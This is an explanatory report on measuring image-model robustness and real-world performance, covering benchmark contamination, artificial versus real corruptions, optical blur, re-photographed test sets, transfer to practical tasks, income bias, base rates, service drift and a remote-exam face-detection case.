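Much of the disagreement goes away once two claims are separated. One is a claim a vendor might make, that its model generalises to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Contamination undermines this claim, because doing well on kinds of damage that were in the training data doesn't show that a model can handle new ones. ImageNet-C is now poor evidence for the claim, at least for web-trained models, and LAION-C is better.

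A vendor might instead claim that its model copes with blur. Training on blurred photographs is a reason to believe this claim. A model that has learned from millions of them and labels new ones correctly has the ability the customer wants, and how it gained that ability hardly matters. Most buyers with a known problem need evidence for this kind of claim, and ImageNet-C is still useful for that. The test photographs have to be new to the model, since a remembered answer supports neither claim. The blur also has to resemble what the customer's cameras produce, because training on one type of blur often doesn't help with another.

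LAION-C's results also mildly support the broader claim. The strongest models got well over half of the images right without any known training on the distortions, so their good results on ImageNet-C are unlikely to come only from having seen similar distortions in training. But exposure still matters, since in the experiment with drawings, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained almost no renditions.

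### Finding out what a model has seen

Someone with access to the training data can search it for copies of test images. *FineVision* (2025) introduces an open collection for training models on images and text, and compares its images with those in 66 public test sets using a network designed to detect copied pictures. It flags every training image whose similarity to a test image exceeds a set threshold. The paper doesn't treat a match as proof of contamination, and the released collection still contains the flagged images.

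Buyers of commercial models rarely have that access, and testing the model from outside is unreliable. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open models on the answers to popular benchmarks and found that existing detection methods either failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method changes the meaning of test items in controlled ways and flags models that do well on the originals but not on the changed versions.

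The simplest precaution is to add a few hundred new photographs that have never been online to the test. If a model does much worse on them than on equally difficult public images, the public score deserves little trust. Tests using LAION-C will eventually need the same precaution. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but its images have been public since 2025, so newer models could have been trained on them.

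## Comparing artificial perturbations with real ones

A computer can add fog to thousands of labelled photographs in minutes, whereas collecting photographs in real fog means waiting for the weather and labelling each new picture. Artificial fog is a useful substitute only if a system's score in it predicts how well the system will do in real fog. A large 2020 study of image labelling found that scores on artificial perturbations predict very little, while a 2025 study of driving scenes found that they predict a good deal. Both findings seem sound, but the studies addressed different questions.

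### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Most conditions were artificial, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Seven used unaltered images from new sources, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames.

Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a high score on new images doesn't show that a model is robust. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary models and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the clean ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

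ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the clean images and acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones. The curve has the form

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ),

and the ordinary models determine w and b. The simpler straight-line formula for ImageNetV2 predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% clean accuracy, so if the model scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

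A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. In the study, networks trained on adversarial images were on average 6.7 points more accurate on one collection of video frames than their clean accuracy predicted. But their clean accuracy was so low that the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and argue that a useful training method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

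### Weak transfer to new photographs

Many training methods gave models high effective robustness on artificial corruptions, but those models did not reliably do better than expected on ImageNetV2. The correlation between effective robustness on the corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, and the results on the other natural collections were similar.

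Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small. In the best case, a model's loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 points to 7.5. A network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

This is strong evidence against using a single average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about fog or noise, because ImageNetV2 isn't made up of foggy or noisy pictures. There was also little variation to predict, since effective robustness in the researchers' chart runs from only about −1 to 2 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about −5 to 20 on the corruptions. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move a score by almost a point, and random error of that size pulls any correlation towards zero.

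Taori and colleagues make a similar reservation, noting that individual corruptions may still predict something and that brightness and Gaussian blur were more closely related to results on the new photographs than most. However, training on brighter or blurrier images didn't give models much effective robustness on those photographs, so a developer can't rely on the correlation to choose how to train a model.

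### What later studies changed

Hendrycks and colleagues, who made ImageNet-R, compared artificial blur with photographs that were blurred when taken. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that they found 1,000 such photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet's category names together with the word "blurry". Four changes that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs: larger models, self-attention (a network design that relates distant parts of an image), varied artificial training images, and pretraining on more data. The combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had the lowest error.

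The benefit did not extend to every kind of new image. Self-attention and pretraining did not help on ImageNet-R, and varied training images did not help on photographs of shop fronts from different cameras, years and countries. A model's performance on artificial blur is probably some guide to its performance on real blur, but much less of a guide to its performance on unfamiliar scenes. A sample of 1,000 photographs is enough to show that a method helps, but too small to rank models within two or three points of each other.

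Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found much higher correlations than Taori and colleagues had. Across 21 models, the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C correlated with the losses on ImageNetV2 (0.86), ObjectNet (0.81) and ImageNet-R (0.57). Part of the disagreement probably arises because Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which isn't corrected for a model's clean accuracy. By the straight-line formula, a model with 70% clean accuracy should lose 12.5 points on ImageNetV2 and one with 80% should lose 11.4, even if neither has any special robustness. The 21 models include ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which are more than eight points apart in clean accuracy, although Laugros and colleagues describe their models' clean accuracy as comparable.

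Their more useful result is that artificial tests match natural collections slightly better, on average, when they draw evenly on different kinds of corruption. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups according to whether training on one helps with another. Tests with three corruptions from each group had an average correlation of 0.75 with five natural collections, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C, although the balanced tests did worse on ImageNetV2 (0.79 against 0.86). A tester who has to use artificial corruptions therefore has some reason to include changes of colour, lighting and position along with noise and blur.

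CLIP, trained on captioned web images, seemed to have far more effective robustness than any ImageNet model. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this to the kind of training data, and reported that a larger training set of the same kind did not change effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, then showed that the advantage depends on which images count as clean. When they measured clean accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, looked more robust than ImageNet models, but they looked less robust when clean accuracy was measured on YFCC. Each group scored low on clean images from the other group's data, so the curve predicted a low score on the shifted images,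 and the group's actual score exceeded that prediction by more.

They predict accuracy from both clean scores. For models trained on captioned images from LAION, average effective robustness over four collections was 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only clean test and 0.0 with two clean tests. These models still label drawings more accurately than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score, but after the correction there is no longer reason to think they learned a general resistance to unfamiliar images. The correction requires knowing the training data, so a buyer can't apply it to most commercial models.

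### Artificial and real weather in driving scenes

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial weather with real weather, using segmentation models, which assign a category such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken in normal weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers tested them on 500 other Cityscapes images, altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

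The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on artificial perturbations and their scores on real ones. The last column gives a rough 95% range from the usual formula for correlations, which treats the 26 listed combinations of segmentation method and underlying network as independent. Many of these combinations are closely related, so the true ranges are wider.

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
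|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather. That seems too strong, because the results for fog and night are compatible with no relationship between artificial and real results. An operator worried about fog would have learned little from testing on artificial fog.

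The name of a corruption is a poor guide to what it predicts. The weak results have plausible causes. The brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to predict performance at night. ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on distance, while in real fog, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, the appearance of a scene depends on its depth, its shape and the light. Oddly, frost predicted real fog better than artificial fog did. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, which may hide about as much detail as fog does. The result may also be partly luck, since a comparison of many pairs of conditions will turn up some that match well.

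Realistic appearance is a poor guide as well. The artificial snow looks quite different from the real snow in ACDC, yet it had the highest correlation. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, controls appearance more carefully. It measured features of real photographs taken in rain and snow, and accepted an artificial severity only if the resulting values fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real ones. This is a good way to choose a realistic severity, but the paper states that the check covers selected features of appearance and does not establish that model rankings carry over to real weather.

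Even a correlation of 0.87 only describes how models perform relative to each other. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be the same. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) studies systems that track a camera's position while mapping its surroundings. It evaluates artificial tests by whether methods fail in the same way and rank in the same order as in real conditions, without assuming that the errors will be the same size.

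### Why both findings can hold

The study by Taori and colleagues is about labelling whole images, while the one by Agnihotri and colleagues is about labelling every pixel. Their real images also differ. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new objects, poses and backgrounds, and their pictures weren't chosen for bad weather. ACDC differs from Cityscapes mainly in weather and light, since both show much the same kind of street. Tests with artificial weather would therefore probably predict results on ACDC better than results on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

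How the studies treat clean accuracy probably matters most. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part of each score that clean accuracy could predict. An invented example with four models shows how much this choice can change the answer.

| Model | Clean score (%) | Artificial fog (%) | Real fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 29 |
| B | 60 | 38 | 31 |
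| C | 80 | 62 | 49 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 51 |

The artificial fog score seems to predict the real fog score well, with a correlation of 0.96, only because both rise with the clean score. Models with a clean score of 60% average 40% in artificial fog and 30% in real fog, and those with a clean score of 80% average 60% and 50%. When these averages are subtracted from each model's fog scores, the correlation is −1. Of two models with the same clean score, the one that does better in artificial fog does worse in real fog.

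The models' general quality may also explain part of the 0.76 in the driving study, though probably not all of it. If it explained everything, artificial fog should have predicted real fog about as well as artificial snow predicted real snow. Calculating effective robustness on ACDC would settle the question, and would require only the models' clean Cityscapes scores and the results Agnihotri and colleagues already have.

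A buyer can use raw robustness scores to tell a weak model from a strong one, but a clean test is usually enough for that. If two models have nearly equal clean scores, the buyer needs to know whether the artificial test adds any useful information, and the evidence from image labelling suggests that it adds little.

### Blur from imperfect lenses

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads each point of light into an even disc. Real lenses produce other shapes, such as a comet or a short line, and the shape can vary between colours and between the centre and edge of a picture. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduces OpticsBench, which tests whether the disc is an adequate substitute for these shapes.

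They described each lens error with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes in optics, and calculated the pattern that a single point of light would form on the sensor. They then blurred ImageNet's validation images with these patterns, using a separate pattern each for red, green and blue. They matched the strength of each pattern to one of the five severities of the disc blur, so only the kind of blur differed. They ran 70 networks on about a million images.

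The networks' accuracy varied a good deal between blurs of matched strength, and their ranking changed too. Müller and colleagues conclude that the disc is only a weak stand-in for real lens errors. At the highest severity of astigmatism, a common lens error, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy and a version trained with DeepAugment lost 52. These results fit with the test on real blurry photographs. A training method that helps with one kind of blur often helps somewhat with others, but close rankings on one kind should not be trusted for another.

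OpticsBench is still an artificial test because it applies the same blur across the whole picture and gives each image one main type of error, while real lenses mix several. Müller and colleagues say that most real lenses blur a whole picture less than the benchmark's stronger settings do, but that a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels high could be degraded that badly. The same presumably goes for a small face.

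Simulated lenses don't always lower scores. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) describes a test on 10,000 driving images in which a simulated three-element lens reduced average precision (AP) from 61% to between 54% and 55%. In another test it covers, a mild simulated lens error raised detection scores for most of six models. An operator who knows the lens should therefore simulate that lens or, better, photograph a few hundred known objects through it.

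### Photographing the test images again

Another approach is to photograph ImageNet images again with a real camera and keep their labels. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture, and also took five pictures of each image with automatic exposure. The resulting 202,000 images have real sensor noise, overexposure and underexposure.

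A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on pictures of it. For ImageNet-ES-Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025) printed 1,000 of the photographs on PVC instead. They took 192,000 pictures of the prints under six lighting arrangements, again with automatic exposure and with 27 manual settings.

Accuracy fell steeply in both collections. The table gives results for some of the 12 models in the 2025 study. The last column shows results for Lens, the researchers' own method, which takes pictures at all the manual settings and keeps the one for which the model's confidence is highest.

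| Model | Originals (%) | ImageNet-ES, automatic (%) | ES-Diverse, automatic (%) | ES-Diverse, Lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 | 82.9 |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 59.8 |

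DINOv2-g, the strongest of them under automatic exposure, lost about ten points on the screen images and 32 on the prints. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a version of CLIP, which fell from 87.6% to 49.0% and 37.7%.

In the first study, Baek and colleagues also tested whether training against artificial corruptions helps with real camera effects, by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs in several ways. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they instead replaced half of the training photographs with rephotographed ones, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose from 49.6% to 55.8%.

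It is still unclear whether the two training methods, which helped on the artificial test, also help on the real one. They gave no benefit there in the small experiment, but in the table above, a ResNet-50 trained with both did 21 points better on ImageNet-ES than a plain one. Baek and colleagues list a larger training collection for that model, which may explain the difference. The small experiment changed fewer things at once, but 1,000 photographs is very little training.

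Software can't restore what the sensor never recorded. If a bright area has reached the maximum value, darkening the file afterwards only turns it grey. When Im and colleagues added digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to methods that adjust CLIP to each new image, one method's accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 55.7% to 49.7%. Combining several pictures taken at different camera settings raised CLIP's accuracy to 87.9%, about the same as on the original images.

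### How much of the drop comes from the procedure

A picture of a printed photograph differs from the original in ways unrelated to lighting or camera settings. The print may be small or coarse, or fill only a small part of the frame. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested how much these differences matter for ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

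They chose 20 of its 1,000 source images at random and photographed them again as prints of two sizes, each with a wide view of the page and with the camera zoomed in, which gave four sets of pictures. In the small prints, a typical image 500 pixels wide was about 2 cm across. The large prints were about 13 cm across. They used the same grid of manual exposure settings as the original benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the same 20 images, with the first two columns averaged over 12 models.

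| Pictures | Automatic exposure (%) | Lens (%) | DINOv2-g, automatic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 89.0 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 95.0 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.0 |

Yuan and colleagues do not say how much of the original drop the procedure caused, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it can matter. The best of the new procedures scored 59 points higher than the released images under automatic exposure. About 34 of those points separate the best procedure from the small, wide-view prints, which most closely imitated the original set-up. Print size and zoom must account for this gap, since the camera and lights stayed the same. The remaining 25 or so points separate the small, wide-view prints from the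 released images. Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes for this difference: print quality, a light meter misled by the white page around the picture, different lighting, and a different camera and lens. They could not test these separately because the original researchers have not published the full procedure.

The 12 models average 90.7% on all 1,000 original photographs. If the 20 images are typical, the large zoomed-in prints lower accuracy by only about three points, compared with 62 for the released pictures. Most of the reported drop could therefore come from the procedure. The whole difference cannot be attributed to it, because the lights were not matched and a soft lamp in front of the print may have been easier for the models than the original lighting. Even so, the 32-point loss of DINOv2-g is not a reliable measure of the effect of ordinary changes in light.

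The choice of procedure also reversed the comparison between Lens and automatic exposure. Lens was almost 21 points better on the released images, but automatic exposure was slightly better in all four new sets. Automatic exposure also led by 62.5% to 51.4% when Yuan and colleagues photographed real objects (scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars) in three kinds of light. That last result is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 12 combinations of object and light. The gain that Im and colleagues report from combining camera settings on ImageNet-ES-Diverse needs the same check.

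ImageNet-ES has not been examined in the same way, but one of its results is suspicious. The 12 models' average accuracy was 59.8% with automatic exposure and 65.6% with manual settings chosen at random, even though some of those settings produce pictures that are almost entirely black or white. The camera may have set its exposure badly because it was photographing a bright screen in a dark room.

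Anyone who builds a test like this should first photograph the prints or screen in good light at a sensible exposure, and use the accuracy on those photographs as the baseline for measuring every later drop. If that baseline is well below the accuracy on the original files, the set-up needs fixing.

### When an artificial test can stand in for a real one

An artificial test can replace a real one for comparing systems if somebody has already run similar systems on both, and the artificial scores predicted the real ones better than scores on clean images did. This evidence has to come from the same task and the same condition. Snow in driving scenes comes closest to meeting this standard, but nobody has yet checked whether the artificial scores predict better than the clean ones. Fog and night in the same scenes do not meet it. The evidence also has to cover more than a handful of systems,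 because with five, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance.

Estimating an error rate takes stronger evidence than ranking systems, since two sets of scores can put systems in the same order and still be 20 points apart. The tester has to show that the system has similar error rates on artificial and real images, with the artificial perturbation set to a strength measured on real pictures. A tester with enough real pictures to show this can usually measure the error rate on them directly, and the artificial images are then mainly useful for repeating the test with little effort after each update.

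Where no such evidence exists, an artificial test is still a reasonable way to look for faults. Failure on mild blur is a reason to investigate a system before installing it, but a system that passes in artificial fog still has to be tested in real fog.

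## Where benchmark images differ from images in use

Photographing real fog and measuring a particular lens's blur deals with camera and lighting differences, but the score may still be a poor guide to errors in use. The organisation using the model may need different categories from the benchmark's, its pictures may come from different places, and the thing it is looking for may be far rarer. The model is also only one part of the system that the organisation's users deal with.

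### ImageNet accuracy and practical tasks

ImageNet's categories include 120 breeds of dog, which few organisations need to tell apart, so organisations usually take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own pictures and categories. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether starting from a better ImageNet model gives a better result. They trained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six collections assembled for practical purposes. For every model and collection, they tried many training settings and kept the best result.

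Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results, but the relationship was weak among the 14 models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the 19 models and for the largest version of CLIP, which the researchers tested separately. The kind of score differs between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The last two columns cover only the 14 models above 70%.

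| Collection | VGG-13 | ConvNeXt-tiny | EfficientNet B4 | Largest CLIP | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Expected gain from 10 more ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 71.6 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 85.4 | – | – |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 75.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye scans, graded for diabetic damage | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
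| Proteins under a microscope | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin lesions, for melanoma | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 89.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

VGG-13, a design from about 2014, scores almost 12 points below EfficientNet B4 on ImageNet but beats it on four of the six practical collections. Three of those leads are under one point and could easily be chance. The small gains in the last column are better evidence than the correlations, which are imprecise because they come from only 14 models. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.6, so there could still be a real benefit on camera-trap pictures.

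A flat trend can also mean that every model is already close to the best possible score. That is probably true of the satellite images, where most models exceeded 99%. The models could still have improved on the eye scans, where the winners of a public competition scored clearly higher than any model Fang and colleagues entered. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images more widely raised a model's score on the competition's scans by about three points. The 14 models differed by less than two points on the researchers' own test scans, so a developer with limited time would probably gain more from better training than from a newer network.

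Kornblith and others had found that ImageNet accuracy predicts results well on 12 other collections. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did, and suggest that this explains the difference. The practical collections have Fréchet inception distances from ImageNet of between 152 and 231, and the web collections between 40 and 183. A web collection of aircraft photographs is further from ImageNet than the camera-trap pictures are, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

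The camera-trap scores also overstate how accurate the models would be at a new site. Fang and colleagues tested on pictures from the same camera locations as the training pictures, and removed the pictures with no animal in them. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife models for the UK, cites earlier work showing that testing at the training locations substantially overstates accuracy elsewhere. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and models learn to use it.

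### Whether newer models change this

Newer models do better on practical tasks, but ImageNet accuracy is still a weak guide to choosing among them. The largest CLIP model beat all 19 ImageNet models on all six collections, by 4.7 points on camera traps and by 1.1 points or less on the others. It also used larger input images, so its web training may not explain all of its lead. Among the smaller CLIP models, one with 76.1% ImageNet accuracy scored 53 on the protein images, while another with 73.3% scored 71.

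*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 more recent models on nine ecology tasks, including camera-trap pictures, drone video and photographs of fungi. The correlation between the models' ranks on ImageNet and on the ecology tasks was 0.55. Among models that scored above 75% on ImageNet, it was 0.42, with a 95% range from 0.15 to 0.65.

Stevens converts the second figure into a 30% chance that ImageNet puts two models in the wrong order. That conversion is valid for Kendall's τ, but the paper uses a different rank correlation, Spearman's ρ. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the chance is nearer 36%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

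DINOv2 and AIMv2, two general-purpose models, both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but on the camera-trap task DINOv2 scored 30.5 out of 100 and AIMv2 20.5. On fungi, the biology model BioCLIP 2 scored 51.0 and SigLIP 2 39.0, although SigLIP 2 scores almost nine points higher on ImageNet. Stevens left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, so full training would produce higher scores and might change the order.

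Models that answer questions about pictures can fail almost completely on camera-trap images until they are trained on the task. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 scored 4.6% on these images before training and 91.1% after it, while InstructBLIP rose from 1.9% to only 12.1%. Both models are old, and a current one might do much better without training, but a buyer should test this rather than infer it from a high ImageNet score.

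New locations also remain difficult. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) calls the failure to generalise to new sites a persistent concern. The study trained models on pictures from the Serengeti, then adapted them to a project in Kenya. Including Serengeti pictures that people had found hard to label made no difference to the results in Kenya.

### Homes in richer and poorer places

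The category "bed" covers different objects in different homes. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects, each recorded with the household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), these incomes range from about $27 to $19,671 a month after adjustment for local prices. One picture filed under "bed" shows a straw mat. A model that answers "mat" has described the object correctly but is marked wrong, so part of any accuracy gap between income groups on these pictures comes from the choice of labels. That answer is still a failure for a customer who needs to know where people sleep.

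The newest figures come from *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how models will perform on new kinds of image. The ranking of models by ImageNet accuracy closely matched their ranking by accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street household photographs, with a correlation of 0.90. The match was much weaker on the ecology tasks. The models that did best by the paper's measure improved accuracy roughly in proportion across income groups, so they gained more percentage points in richer homes, where accuracy was already higher.

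Improving a model's accuracy by the same proportion in richer and poorer homes can widen the gap between them. If a model labels 70% of objects correctly in richer homes and 50% in poorer ones, and a better model raises both figures by a tenth, to 77% and 55%, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 22. An operator who serves poorer households can't assume that the next model will close the gap.

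Incomes in that test ran from $210 to $1,841 a month, a much narrower range than in the full collection, so the test seems to leave out the richest and poorest homes. The paper's predictions were also less accurate for low-income households (a rank correlation of 0.78) than for high-income ones (0.87).

Differences in accuracy between countries depend heavily on the model. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four models on naming the city shown in street photographs. They were right for 37.4% of pictures from African countries and 56.5% from a group made up mainly of Western countries. The gap was 9.7 points for Gemini and 26.8 for GPT-4o. Guessing a city requires knowledge that labelling a chair does not, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in object labelling. But such a large difference between two products from the same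 period is a reason to measure the gap for the particular product in use.

### How common the target is

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the images that contain the target. Its specificity is also 95%, so it correctly ignores 95% of the images that don't contain it. If a share p of all images contain the target, s is the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of the detector's positive answers that are right is

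s × p / [ s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) ].

The table applies this to 10,000 images.

| Images with the target | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 500 | 2% |

Every row describes the same detector. In a balanced collection, where half the images contain the target, 95% of its positive answers are correct. If only one image in a hundred contains the target in use, five out of six positive answers will be false.

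Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each one, the detector has reduced the images to check from 10,000 to 590 and missed five targets, which many operators would accept. If an alarm locks a door or leads to an accusation of cheating, the same detector is unusable. Human review can't recover the five missed targets, because nobody looks at the images that raised no alarm.

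If one image in a hundred contains a target and the detector's sensitivity is unchanged, it could raise only five false alarms on 9,900 images without the target for 95% of its alarms to be right. That is a specificity of 99.95%. To support a claim of that specificity, a tester needs about 6,000 independent images without the target and no false alarms on any of them. Few benchmarks have such a set, and the camera-trap test by Fang and colleagues had no empty pictures.

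Some scores do not depend on how common the target is, so they can hide the problem. The melanoma collection uses one of these, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In that collection, 8.8% of the lesions are malignant, so about 65% of the positive results from a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would be correct. At a clinic where 1% of lesions are malignant, only 16% would be correct, even though the area under the curve could be the same.

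All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as on the benchmark. They may differ, because benchmark images without the target can be easier or harder than those from a deployed camera.

### Cropping, video and retries

A labelling benchmark gives the model one picture and accepts one answer, but in use, another program often finds the object and crops the picture first. Cropping helps because the result looks more like an ImageNet photograph, with the object filling much of the frame. But *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* warns that the cropping program may fail to put a box around the animal in difficult pictures. If it finds 90% of the animals and the classifier names 90% of those correctly, the system correctly names 81% of all the animals, while a test of the classifier on ready-made crops would give 90%.

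A system that uses video can perform better than its score on single pictures suggests. Fang and colleagues note that some camera-trap pictures labelled with an animal don't show it, because every frame in a burst gets the same label. No model can reliably name an animal in an empty frame, but a system that looks at the whole burst needs only one frame that shows the animal clearly. More frames also create more chances for a false alarm. If a system raises an alarm on any single frame and has a false alarm rate of one per 1,000 frames, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of 20-frame bursts, assuming the errors are independent.

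Retries help only when the cause of the failure changes between attempts. If a face detector misses 7% of people on the first photograph and the failures are independent, a second photograph reduces that to about 0.5%. If the detector fails because the room is dark or because it works badly on that person's face, it will miss most of the 7% again. The overall score on single photographs would be the same in both cases, so a tester needs several photographs of each person, taken the way a user would take them, to find out which applies.

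Users also learn what kind of picture works. They move closer, turn on a lamp or remove their glasses, so the final picture may be easier for the system to process than the benchmark images. The organisation should count the time and trouble this takes as part of the system's performance.

### Services that change without notice

A benchmark result describes one version of a model, while a customer of a commercial service gets whichever version the vendor is running that day. Chen and colleagues found changes in most of the services they followed. They later collected new answers from some of these services after six months, and many predictions had already changed. Accuracy changed a lot for services that list several objects in an image, and less for the text services in the same comparison. Even so, the accuracy of IBM's service for finding names in text fell from 50% to 45% between March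 and August 2022.

Cummaudo and colleagues found that labels from three services drifted over 11 months, but they did not reveal which result belonged to which company, so a customer can't use their findings to pick a stable service. It is more practical to keep a fixed set of labelled images and send it to the service regularly. With the same 1,000 images and labels each time, the customer can see which answers changed and whether they improved. Some vendors let customers stay on a named version for a while, but this only postpones the changes.

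### Face detection in remote exams

Exam supervision software was one of the first uses of face detection in which a missed face put the person at an immediate disadvantage. In the best-documented case, Robin Pocornie, a student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams at home during the coronavirus pandemic, supervised by the program Proctorio. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reports that the program sometimes removed her from an exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". She said she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*.

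The messages suggest that face detection failed, since the software reported that it could not find a face, but the cause is less clear. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim decision that presumed discrimination. According to Erasmus Magazine, the decision relied partly on research showing that facial recognition generally works less well on people with dark skin. That research is weaker evidence about detection, which can fail for different reasons than recognition.

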